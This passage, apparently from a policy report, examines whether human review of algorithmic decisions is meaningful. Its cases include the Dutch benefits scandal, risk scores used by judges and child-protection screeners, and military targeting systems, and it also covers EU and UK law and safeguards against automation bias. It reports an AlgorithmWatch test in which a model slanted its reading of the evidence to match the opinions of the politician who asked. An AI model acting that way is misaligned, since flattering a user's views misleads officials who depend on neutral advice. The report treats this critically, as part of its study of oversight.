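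The model therefore only selected which applications a person would examine, and did not recommend a decision on them. Reviewers saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection, so they couldn't defer to the score, though they may have guessed that a selected file was suspect.

Nor did they reduce the benefit every time. The office's figures for 2014 to 2019, in *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, give these outcomes:

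| Outcome of the review | Childcare benefit (26,054 cases) | Rent benefit (66,828 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 39% | 39% |
| Lowered | 24% | 29% |
| Unchanged | 30% | 26% |
| Raised | 7% | 6% |

Reviewers thus left the benefit unchanged or raised it in 37% of the childcare cases. If we treat the model's selection of a case as a sign that something was wrong, reviewers disagreed fairly often.

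But a lowered or stopped benefit doesn't prove that the applicant had made a mistake. The ministry admitted in its letter that reviewers wrongly corrected benefits when parents did not send documents or the office failed to record them properly. In childcare cases where the office wrote to ask for evidence, 43% of parents sent none. Reviewers stopped the benefit in 10,181 childcare cases, yet only 7,222 of all the reviewed cases ended without a final award for the year. At least 2,959 of the parents whose benefit was stopped must have been entitled to something, although some may have been entitled for only part of the year.

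The reviewers' decisions also fed back into the model. Staff had trained it on applications that earlier reviewers had judged correct or incorrect, and they kept adding new examples, including cases the model had selected. If reviewers treated an unanswered letter as an incorrect application, the model would have become better at finding people who don't answer letters. The office also added some randomly chosen applications, which would have exposed the model to more ordinary cases but not corrected how reviewers judged them.

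One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled this unlawful and discriminatory. But someone with both Dutch and Moroccan nationality counted as Dutch, so this input can't explain why, as the press reported at the time, families with dual nationality suffered so much in the scandal. The Ministerie van Financiën disclosed in a second letter, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), that another input was used to show how long someone had been in the country. It also found that the people selected were disproportionately single, poor and without Dutch nationality.

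A reviewer who sees one file at a time can't notice a pattern like that. In *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), Amnesty International criticised the office for not telling reviewers why an applicant had a high score, and said the system had no meaningful human oversight. Hiding the score probably protected reviewers from automation bias, but it also meant they could judge the application and not how it had been selected. Their managers could have judged the selection, but by the ministry's own account they evaluated the model's technical performance and financial yield, and gave too little thought to its purpose and overall results until late 2019.

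#### What the law and the managers did

Most of the harm came from what happened after a selection. The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry, reported in *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), traced this harm to a 2005 law. The Council of State, which advises on legislation, had recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, arguing in effect that the benefits office had so many payments to handle that it should operate like a machine.

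Under the "all or nothing" approach, a parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare bill could lose the whole benefit and have to repay it. If officials suspected malice or gross negligence, they refused a personal payment plan and demanded the money in 24 equal instalments. Administrative courts accepted the "all or nothing" approach until October 2019.

In 2013, newspapers and broadcasters exposed a Bulgarian gang that had collected Dutch benefits using fake addresses. Ministers demanded tougher checks, and the finance ministry gave the benefits office €25 million for them, on condition that it recoup the same amount every year by reducing incorrect awards. The office operated on that basis until 2019. A special anti-fraud team targeted childcare agencies it suspected, and the office stopped payments to all their customers before investigating individual parents.

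All of this could have happened without a model. A second inquiry, reported in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), blamed the cabinet, parliament, the agencies and the courts. It concluded that the financial targets had given officials a reason to look for more fraud even where there was none.

The benefits office later tried to separate the model's effect from that of the system around it. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) compared 1,200 files that the model had selected with 1,200 that had reached reviewers in other ways. Reviewers had telephoned the applicant or someone else involved in 140 of the model's cases and 83 of the others. In childcare cases where parents didn't fully answer a request for documents, reviewers sent a reminder in 32% of those the model had selected and 7% of the rest. The study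 concluded that reviewers showed no sign of treating the model's cases more harshly.

This is evidence against blaming the model for how reviewers behaved, but it doesn't show that they behaved well. The study deliberately did not assess whether the decisions were right, and a reminder rate of 32% is low. The comparison cases for rent benefit also turned out to be unsuitable. Two outside professors checked the design and results, but the office's own staff read the files.

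The model still mattered because it helped determine which families went through this process. Of the 20,022 people whose childcare applications it selected, the state has recognised 4,451 (22%) as victims of the scandal, though this doesn't show that the selection was the cause. In its 2022 letter, the ministry corrected an earlier denial to parliament and said that staff had added the risk scores to assessments of suspected abuse, which could go on to the fraud teams. If anyone in the scandal deferred to a score, it was most likely the officials handling these assessments, because they could see it.

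Early warnings came mostly from outside the review. A deputy ombudsman questioned the nationality input in 2013. That year, officials in the social affairs ministry reported that full repayment was a harsh penalty for parents who hadn't known the rules, and some of the parents wrote to the minister. The National Ombudsman published a critical report in 2017. Only about 6% of the childcare cases that the model had selected drew formal objections, and fewer than 1% led to appeals.

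The Dutch state now uses algorithms to sort the victims' applications for compensation. According to its public register of algorithms, the Algoritmeregister, an employee reviews every case and can depart from the algorithm's result. Officially, though, employees also decided every case under the old model.

Local governments used similar systems. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, Rotterdam ranked all its welfare recipients by risk between 2017 and 2021, using 315 pieces of information about each, and sent about 1,000 a year for investigation. Some of the inputs were caseworkers' subjective assessments, so an investigator who rejected a high risk score might have been overruling a colleague's opinion that had contributed to it.

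### Judges and child-protection workers who resisted

In 2011 Kentucky began requiring a risk assessment of defendants before judges decided whether to detain them until trial. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar, compared detention rates before and after the change. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's summary of her 2018 study, judges released more people at first, but the increase had almost disappeared within a few years, even though judges still received the risk scores.

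This is almost the reverse of rubber-stamping. Fear of blame may explain it, because it pushes judges mainly towards detention.

Stevenson also found that judges were more likely to override a low score for a Black defendant than a similar score for a white one. This may reflect selective adherence, but a statewide gap could also arise without any judge treating the two groups differently, if judges in mostly white counties followed the scores more often than judges elsewhere. In either case, Black defendants would have gained less from the reform.

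The strongest evidence of useful resistance comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A computer tool gives them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the child. For a time, a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs and display some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova worked out what the scores should have been and compared the screeners' decisions with both the displayed and the corrected scores.

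The screeners were less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong, even for very high scores, which they could set aside only with a supervisor's approval. Their overrides were therefore better than random, and they were made during ordinary work, in decisions that affected real children.

The screeners had also heard the caller's story and could look up the family's records themselves, so when a software fault distorted the score, their other information was unaffected. The study is less informative about errors that the screeners and the tool would share, such as those caused by a misleading entry in the family's records.

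Judges have begun to consult language models as well as risk scores. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) mentions a Colombian judge who used AI to help with a ruling in 2023, and the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom, who has asked it about the ordinary meaning of words in a law. It also notes that a judge may have no duty to disclose such use. Stevenson could study Kentucky because the state recorded both the scores and the decisions, but a private conversation with a chatbot leaves no comparable record.

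### Targets approved in seconds

The best-known military case rests on anonymous testimony. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an account in the Israeli magazine *+972* based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said that a system called Lavender rated Palestinians there by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man.

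The Israeli military disputes this. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful.

If the officers' account is right, the check was rubber-stamping by almost any standard. At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Confirming that the target was a man could catch a mistake only if the machine had marked a woman, so it would miss a man marked by mistake because of his name or telephone. The signing panel's rule about missing pages had the same defect.

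The officers also said that the army had first checked a sample of several hundred targets by hand and found Lavender right about 90% of the time. The trusting panel ran a similar check before it adopted its machine. But if the 10% error rate held for Lavender's whole list, 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. A bombing also can't be reversed, whereas a claimant who loses an appeal can go to a higher court. A test of the machine can justify following it in most cases only if the remaining errors are tolerable.

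The US military's Maven system uses AI to pick out possible targets in satellite images and other data. In 2024 Katrina Manson of Bloomberg described exercises by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in which a targeting officer could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it. Soldiers identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%, and less than 30% in snow. The software has probably improved a good deal since then, but at the time it sped up approval in a task that people did better than it did.

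The United States also used Maven in its 2026 strikes on Iran. American officials have long maintained that a person checks every step that involves the system. This claim describes formal authority, and it could be true whether an officer looks at a target for ten minutes or ten seconds. To judge who had real authority over the strikes, an investigator would need to know how long officers spent on each proposed target and how many they rejected. The exercise figures can't replace this information, because officers may work more slowly when the targets are real, or faster when the enemy is shooting back.

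### Advice to ministers and parliaments

A minister who asks a chatbot for ideas isn't formally approving a recommendation, so there is nothing to override and no record of an approval. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch studied the governments of Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom for *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often used chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He would ask for two or three more ideas, think about them and ask again, usually in four or five rounds. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information law, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister.

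Both statements may be sincere if the ministry counts only official business. But a minister's thoughts about digital policy are hard to separate from his job, and this count leaves out the most important use.

Britain has released a little more. *New Scientist* requested and obtained seven questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT, including why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The government rejected broader requests as vexatious. Its in-house chatbot, Redbox, had more than 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week in the summer of 2025, or about five per user. By October the government was winding it down, partly because departments could get commercial chatbots. These figures don't show whether anyone took the advice.

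AlgorithmWatch also tested how AI models might answer officials who asked them to assess the evidence. One prompt asked a model to answer two emails about AI regulation from the offices of Saskia Esken, a centre-left politician, and Friedrich Merz, a conservative. Both emails asked which position the evidence most strongly supported. The model favoured strong regulation in its reply to Esken's office and caution about regulation in its reply to Merz's, each with "medium confidence".

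AlgorithmWatch presents this as the effect of changing the politician's name, but the two emails also stated opposite worries about regulation, so the model may have been matching the sender's opinion more than the sender's party. The distinction matters little to an official, because real emails from politicians contain opinions too. In another test, a model rated the same argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to a university institute, and at 0.58 when it was attributed to a foundation known for opposing nuclear power. A human reader might well rate it higher coming from the foundation, since an argument that persuades its usual opponents may be unusually good.

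These were small trials, and AlgorithmWatch notes that similar changes often made no difference. But a minister could check every fact in a summary like this and find nothing wrong. Someone would have to ask the question again from the other side to discover the slant.

In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs that followed a simple formula. Observers found that several chatbots suggested much the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch calls the connection unprovable, and officials could have thought of such a simple formula without a chatbot.

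#### Laws and repeals

In 2023 the city of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance about replacing stolen water meters. According to Schneier and Sanders, this made Brazil the first country to pass a law written entirely by AI. The Associated Press reported that the councillor who proposed it had used ChatGPT and told his colleagues only after they had passed it unanimously. The vote alone doesn't show that the councillors rubber-stamped the text, since they may have read it closely and liked it. But they didn't know they had a reason to check for the kinds of error a chatbot makes.

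Schneier and Sanders also report that the French government built a model to help parliament handle amendments, and that 20% of staff in American state legislatures were using AI by the end of 2024. Much of a legislator's work is choosing between texts drafted by others, often lobbyists. Schneier and Sanders would sometimes prefer a legislator to draft with a trustworthy AI tool under his own control. They fear that party leaders or interest groups will use the same technology to supply the text to everyone.

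The American government's plans for repealing regulations come close to that fear. *AI in Government*, a 2025 essay by Schneier and Sanders on Schneier on Security, describes an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" from the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk once led. The office meant to use the tool to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. At one hour per rule, reviewing those 100,000 rules would take about 60 lawyers a full year. If the plan were to go much faster, people would just be approving a list.

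Supporters of such tools openly want less regulation, and Schneier and Sanders argue that the AI here serves people with partisan aims. The official who sets the target and writes the instructions controls the agenda, so power has not mainly passed to a machine. A civil servant who signs off on the list may be deferring to that official while appearing to defer to the software.

No one knows how often officials adopt an AI system's advice in policy work. Users and messages are easy to count, but measuring adoption would require the prompt, the answer, the final document and a guess at what the official would have written alone. Some of AlgorithmWatch's sources describe AI use in public administration as widespread and often undocumented. We should therefore be as cautious about claims that chatbots already shape policy as about assurances that they don't.

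### Where review failed and where it held

Too little time and too many cases may be enough to explain a failed check in military targeting, but the Dutch benefits office is a counterexample. It chose the number of files each month to fit the staff available, and the reviewers still took benefits away from people who had made small mistakes. They could judge whether each file met the rules, but the rules left them little room to decide that the penalty was absurd.

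The Dutch office also had a financial target, which made each stopped payment count as a success. Schneier and Sanders describe a similar incentive in Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. In 2025 the programme began to reward contractors financially for using AI to reject "wasteful" treatments quickly. A reviewer in such a scheme has more reason to catch the machine's mistaken approvals than its mistaken refusals. Schneier and Sanders note that the same technology could shorten the wait for necessary treatment if the government paid for that instead.

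Blame has much the same effect, but what officials are blamed for can change. After the Bulgarian fraud, Dutch officials had most to fear from paying someone who wasn't entitled. By February 2021 they had just seen a government fall for being too harsh, and the civil servants in the experiment were wary of both the algorithm and the stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc see this as a hopeful sign that officials can learn from an exposed scandal, though they don't know how long the lesson lasts.

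People who did go against the machine's recommendation usually had information of their own. The school boards had a written assessment, and the call screeners had heard the caller. An intelligence officer with 20 seconds has very little, and so does an official who asks a chatbot to summarise a subject because she doesn't know it. It probably also helped that screeners in Allegheny County could act on a doubt just by asking a supervisor.

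Even good reviewers would not have found the worst fault in the Dutch model, because it lay in who was selected, which no single file could show. A data protection authority and analysts who compared thousands of cases at once found it. An institution that relies only on case-by-case approval has nobody in a position to make such comparisons.

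## When a human review counts, and what makes it work

When a claimant loses a benefit because a panel signed a machine's recommendation, European and British law sometimes allow her to argue that nobody really decided her case. Whether a reviewer would have caught the mistake is a separate question, and the evidence supports some of the usual safeguards much better than others.

### When a score is already the decision

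Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises, or the person has explicitly consented to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the outcome and demand that a human intervene.

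An organisation could try to avoid all this by having an employee sign each decision. The EU Court of Justice's 2023 judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* made that harder. A lender had refused a loan to the claimant, OQ, after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

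The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also said that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score to OQ, and the bank couldn't, because it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Article 22 therefore prohibits such scoring unless an exception applies.

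The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it. Such findings can mislead, because the reviewing panel and the signing panel follow the machine equally often. A court would also have to ask how the members would have voted without the recommendation.

Spanish police present the same difficulty when they use VioGén, a system that estimates the risk of domestic violence. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), cites an external audit which found that officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS suggests that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, an office should presume that the system is deciding by itself and organise its oversight accordingly.

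### The British test

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 with new rules in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies the test must consider how far the decision came from profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person. This test comes closer to describing the difference between the panels than the word "solely" does.

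However, the consequences are milder than in the EU. Most fully automated decisions are lawful as long as the organisation tells people about them, lets them make representations and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as the medical letters in an appeals file, need either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a legal or contractual basis.

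An organisation that describes its review as meaningful escapes these duties, so it has a reason to exaggerate. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that employers tended to call the tools decision support. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

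In March 2026 the regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance called *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026), the draft requires someone to review every decision, so spot checks are not enough. The trusting panel would fail this test on every file that nobody reads. That seems fair, because the panel could keep trusting the machine but would have to give those claimants a way to contest the decisions.

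The guidance was still a draft in August 2026. A statutory code will follow, and courts will have to take it into account, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The American campaign group EPIC objects that the guidance covers an extremely narrow set of decisions. The guidance doesn't cover a panel whose members read each file properly and then defer to the AI anyway.

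Whether a human review counts also depends on the Act's wording. For the intelligence services, a decision is not "entirely automated" if a person merely has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, so the signing panel would easily pass that test.

### Oversight by design, from 2027

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires companies to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias by name and requires that reviewers be enabled to "remain aware" of it.

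Awareness is a modest remedy. A judge who follows a recommendation for fear of blame may be fully aware of what she is doing. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the focus on the companies that supply AI systems neglects design and working context as causes of the bias. A supplier can put a warning on the screen, but the office decides whether a panel gets sixty files in an afternoon. (A separate article does require the office to assign competent people with the necessary training and authority.)

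Article 14 is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have verified it separately. If each would catch half of all false matches, and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch 75%. The second check adds less if the second person can see that the first approved the match, as in the chain of signatures at Starbucks Korea. However, EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement, and they are probably among the main users.

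The high-risk duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. The AI Act dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Rule | What a court or regulator would ask | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Did the decision rest solely on automated processing? | May 2018 |
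| UK rules on automated decisions | Was there meaningful human involvement? | 5 February 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14, for uses such as credit and recruitment | Can people oversee the system effectively? | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14, for AI inside regulated products | The same | 2 August 2028 |

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The announcement by the UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham was mainly concerned with AI that improves itself without human direction, which is a very different case from a welfare appeal. But a commitment to human oversight would still need a test like the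 ones above, because otherwise a panel that only signs the AI's recommendations would satisfy it.

### Control without a person at the button

The phrase "meaningful human control" became common in debates about autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a more exact sense in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), with two conditions:

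- *Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people involved, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- *Tracing* means that the system's acts can be traced to at least one person in its design or use who understands what it can do, and who understands that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

The system includes the people and rules around the machine, so control doesn't depend on someone approving each output. The trusting panel could satisfy both conditions, provided its members understand the machine's limits and its outputs properly reflect a claimant's reasons. The signing panel fails at least the second condition, unless someone else, such as the manager who bought the machine, understands enough to take responsibility.

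Tracking also explains better than the legal tests what was wrong at the Dutch benefits office. People reviewed every file the risk model selected, so a lawyer could say humans were involved. But the rules almost never allowed a parent's reasons, however good, to change the penalty.

One objection is that the Dutch system responded very well to the reasons of ministers who wanted to recover money. The theory requires the system to respond to the *relevant* reasons, and people who disagree about welfare will disagree about which reasons are relevant. It is also hard to say how responsive a system must be before humans count as controlling it.

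Still, the theory suggests adding a second check to the reversal test for rubber-stamping. The panel's vote should usually stay the same when an auditor reverses the machine's recommendation, but it should change when she changes a fact that ought to matter, such as the date the office posted its letter. Without the second check, a panel that always dismisses appeals would pass.

### Does the promise of a human check do harm?

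In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He argues that the policies can make things worse, because they give false reassurance and governments use them to justify algorithms that should have been improved or rejected. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the front-line official rather than on whoever chose the system.

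Suppose an agency considers a machine that is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, which nobody would accept. The agency promises that reviewers will catch 90 of those errors, and the public accepts the remaining ten. If the reviewers in fact catch 20, the public gets 80 wrong decisions from a system it would have refused without the promise. (This assumes that the reviewers never overturn a correct recommendation.)

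The EDPS makes a similar criticism. One of its examples is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended some unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. Its suppliers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, or did not understand the system well enough, to challenge its recommendations confidently. Johannes Walter, a researcher interviewed for IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, complains that too many people see human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once someone is overseeing it.

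Experience and good intentions don't solve the problem either. The EDPS cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, and wrong AI suggestions made them significantly less accurate, whatever their experience. It also describes field experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

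A defender of oversight can reply that people sometimes catch a machine's errors, as the call screeners in Allegheny County did. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sarah Sterz and colleagues: the reviewer needs a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to act on her own judgement, and intentions that fit the role. The screeners seem to have met all four, while the Dutch reviewers lacked the freedom to act on their own judgement. On this view, Green's evidence is a reason to enforce the conditions rather than give up on reviewers.

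Another reply is that claimants would be worse off without a requirement for human involvement. OQ had a case against SCHUFA only because the law distinguishes human decisions from automated ones. But Green proposes another safeguard in its place. He wants agencies to justify their use of an algorithm beforehand, with evidence that any human oversight they rely on will work, and to submit that justification to democratic review.

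Under that proposal, the people who review the agency's evidence could rubber-stamp it too. The legal scholar Johann Laux has developed an answer that the EDPS calls institutionalised distrust. It includes fixed terms or rotation for overseers, decisions by more than one body, and a right to challenge the overseers in court. These arrangements are meant to limit the damage on the assumption that some overseers will be careless or biased.

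Green seems right to put the burden of proof on the agency. An agency that relies on reviewers to make a bad machine acceptable should be able to show how many errors they catch. If it can't, it should assume they catch none and ask whether the machine would still be good enough. The reviewers might still be useful, but nobody would be depending on an unmeasured check.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

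#### Deciding before seeing the advice

An office can ask reviewers to record their own judgement before showing them the machine's. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues asked people to judge whether defendants were guilty, with support from what they believed was an AI. When the support was wrong, people were less accurate, particularly if they saw it before giving their own judgement. This fits the finding that pathology experts and cadets rarely abandoned correct first answers, although those experiments didn't vary the order.

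In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of interrupting quick agreement with an AI. They asked 199 online participants to swap ingredients in meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to ask for it, and others had to wait for it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with only showing an explanation, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

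The main drawback is that a member who reads the whole file first saves none of the forty minutes the machine was supposed to save. But the office gets a record of how often its staff change their answers to match the machine, which it could otherwise get only by running an experiment. For this reason, the EDPS recommends that reviewers record their own decision first when the task isn't urgent. Some people may also stick to a wrong first answer, so the office should count the errors that good advice fails to correct.

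#### Explanations, including a warning about bias

Explanations have had mixed results. They helped people recover from wrong answers on law school questions, but in other tasks they made people agree more with both right and wrong predictions. The EDPS also describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. Their choices became significantly less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited, easy-to-understand explanation.

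Another kind of explanation warns reviewers about the AI's faults. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. Their participants were 48 Americans with no special training, who decided whether to grant parole. A chart showed how strongly the AI was supposedly biased against an ethnic group and which inputs contributed to the bias. The researchers simulated both the chart and the AI's advice, which was right exactly half the time.

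| | Alone | With AI advice | With AI advice and the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| Average gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap that luck alone would produce | about 27 points | about 19 points | about 14 points |
| Usability, out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

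The chart had no significant effect on agreement with the AI. Daish and colleagues' main finding is that it made decisions fairer, cutting the gap between the two groups of candidates by more than half compared with deciding alone.

The fourth row, which is not from the study, casts doubt on that. It shows gaps calculated from chance alone, and they fall in much the same way as the observed ones. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, half of them for each ethnic group. Even someone with no bias, who is right 60% of the time on both groups, will do better on one of them by chance, and the difference tends to be larger when there are fewer cases. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation beforehand that the unequal numbers were not a problem, but asking more questions could account for the entire improvement. Repeating the experiment with equal numbers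 would be an inexpensive way to settle this.

The chart's drawbacks are clearer. Participants found the tool significantly harder to use with it, and they correctly identified the direction of the bias only 60% of the time.

#### Planted errors

Airport screening software inserts images of fictional weapons into bag scans at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the operator whether she caught them. The EDPS recommends similar tests to keep other reviewers alert when real errors are rare, but it gives no figure for the improvement.

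A stronger reason to plant errors is to measure how well a reviewer catches them, since real errors are often too rare to show this. If the office plants 50 in a year and she catches 25, her true rate of catching such errors is probably between 36% and 64%. Planting errors also lowers the bonus needed to make careful work worthwhile. With a machine that is wrong in 0.1% of cases, it takes a bonus of about $20,000 per error caught to justify a check that costs $20. Planting 50 errors per 1,000 real cases cuts that bonus to about $400.

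If a panel of five spends forty minutes on each file, 50 planted files a year take about 167 hours of members' time. Someone also has to withdraw the planted files before the office sends anyone a letter about them. The results cover only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant in a single file, so they miss faults like the Dutch model's skewed selection of families.

#### Limits on caseload

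The signing panel needs more time per file. It is less certain how much extra time helps once reviewers have enough to do the review. Shaw and Nave's puzzle solvers followed wrong advice about as often with 30 seconds per puzzle as with unlimited time. But the EDPS cites aviation research suggesting that time pressure makes automation bias worse.

More time lets reviewers check a recommendation but gives them no reason to. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers could override the result, but according to the EDPS they had excessive workloads and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides. Lower caseloads would not have fixed the lack of training or the pressure from managers.

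It also takes the most staff time of these measures. Giving the signing panel forty minutes per file would take another 3,083 hours of members' time a year for 1,000 appeals, or roughly two full-time posts. An office without the staff for this might do better to read some files properly, as the trusting panel does, and admit that it doesn't review the others.

#### A duty to give reasons

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that students made fewer automation errors in a simulated flight task when they knew they would have to account for their accuracy or overall performance. Requiring written reasons might have a similar effect, because a reviewer who has to explain why she agrees must find support in the file. But the experiment tested accountability in general, not written reasons, and the students had no backlog of cases, as reviewers may.

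Requiring a reviewer to give reasons may not serve its purpose if a language model drafts them. An office could forbid this, or require the reviewer to write one sentence about a fact in the file that the machine's draft doesn't mention. Nobody seems to have tested such a rule. If the sentence took five minutes per file, a panel's chair would spend about 83 hours a year on 1,000 appeals, which is little enough to justify a trial.

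The duty has to cover agreements as well as overrides, or it only makes it harder to disagree with the machine.

#### An assigned dissenter

One dissenter can have a large effect, as Tsuchiya and Baba found when two AIs were wrong and a third was right. But if the AI's recommendations are usually right, someone assigned to argue against all of them will usually be wrong, and colleagues may learn to ignore them.

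Chiang, Lu and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024) by adding a language model that argued against either the AI's recommendation or the majority's view. The results suggest that arguing against the recommendation can help groups rely on AI more appropriately, and participants generally did not report a much heavier workload. This evidence is promising but limited. If an office used the same model for both the recommendation and the objection, the objection might also have the same blind spots.

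Sincere disagreement probably works better than an assigned devil's advocate. In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a real dissenter stimulated more original thinking in a group. A panel can't appoint someone to disagree sincerely, but it can let members record a private vote before anyone speaks, so that those who disagree find out they are not alone.

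#### Appeal by the person affected

Claimants often know things that neither the machine nor the reviewer knows, and they have a strong reason to look for mistakes. In 2020, a grading algorithm in England gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change the algorithm's use. Students could compare their grades with their teachers' predictions. After they protested, the government dropped the algorithm's grades within days.

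Most people who receive a wrong decision have no such comparison and don't complain. If people appealed 6 of every 100 wrong refusals, roughly the rate of formal objections in the Dutch childcare cases, and won every time, 94 wrong refusals would remain. Appeals also shift the work onto the claimant, who may be ill or short of money. This report cites no experiments comparing an office with easy appeals to one without, so the size of the benefit is a guess.

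An appeal helps more if people know why they lost, which is what OQ wanted from SCHUFA. It also needs a reviewer who starts from the file rather than the first decision, because a second official who sees the machine's advice and a colleague's signature has two reasons to agree. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticises research on oversight for concentrating on the professional who uses the machine and neglecting the person it affects. Ji adds that the forms of redress researchers study usually begin after the institution has decided what counts as success. For example, a claimant can argue on appeal that she meets the conditions for a benefit, but she has no say in what they are.

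### RAND's proposals for whole institutions

These measures all concern single decisions or offices. Moon and Boudreaux, whose RAND paper counts decisive coalitions, propose four others to track how control shifts across an institution. Nobody has tested these four yet, so the examples here only illustrate how an appeals panel might apply them.

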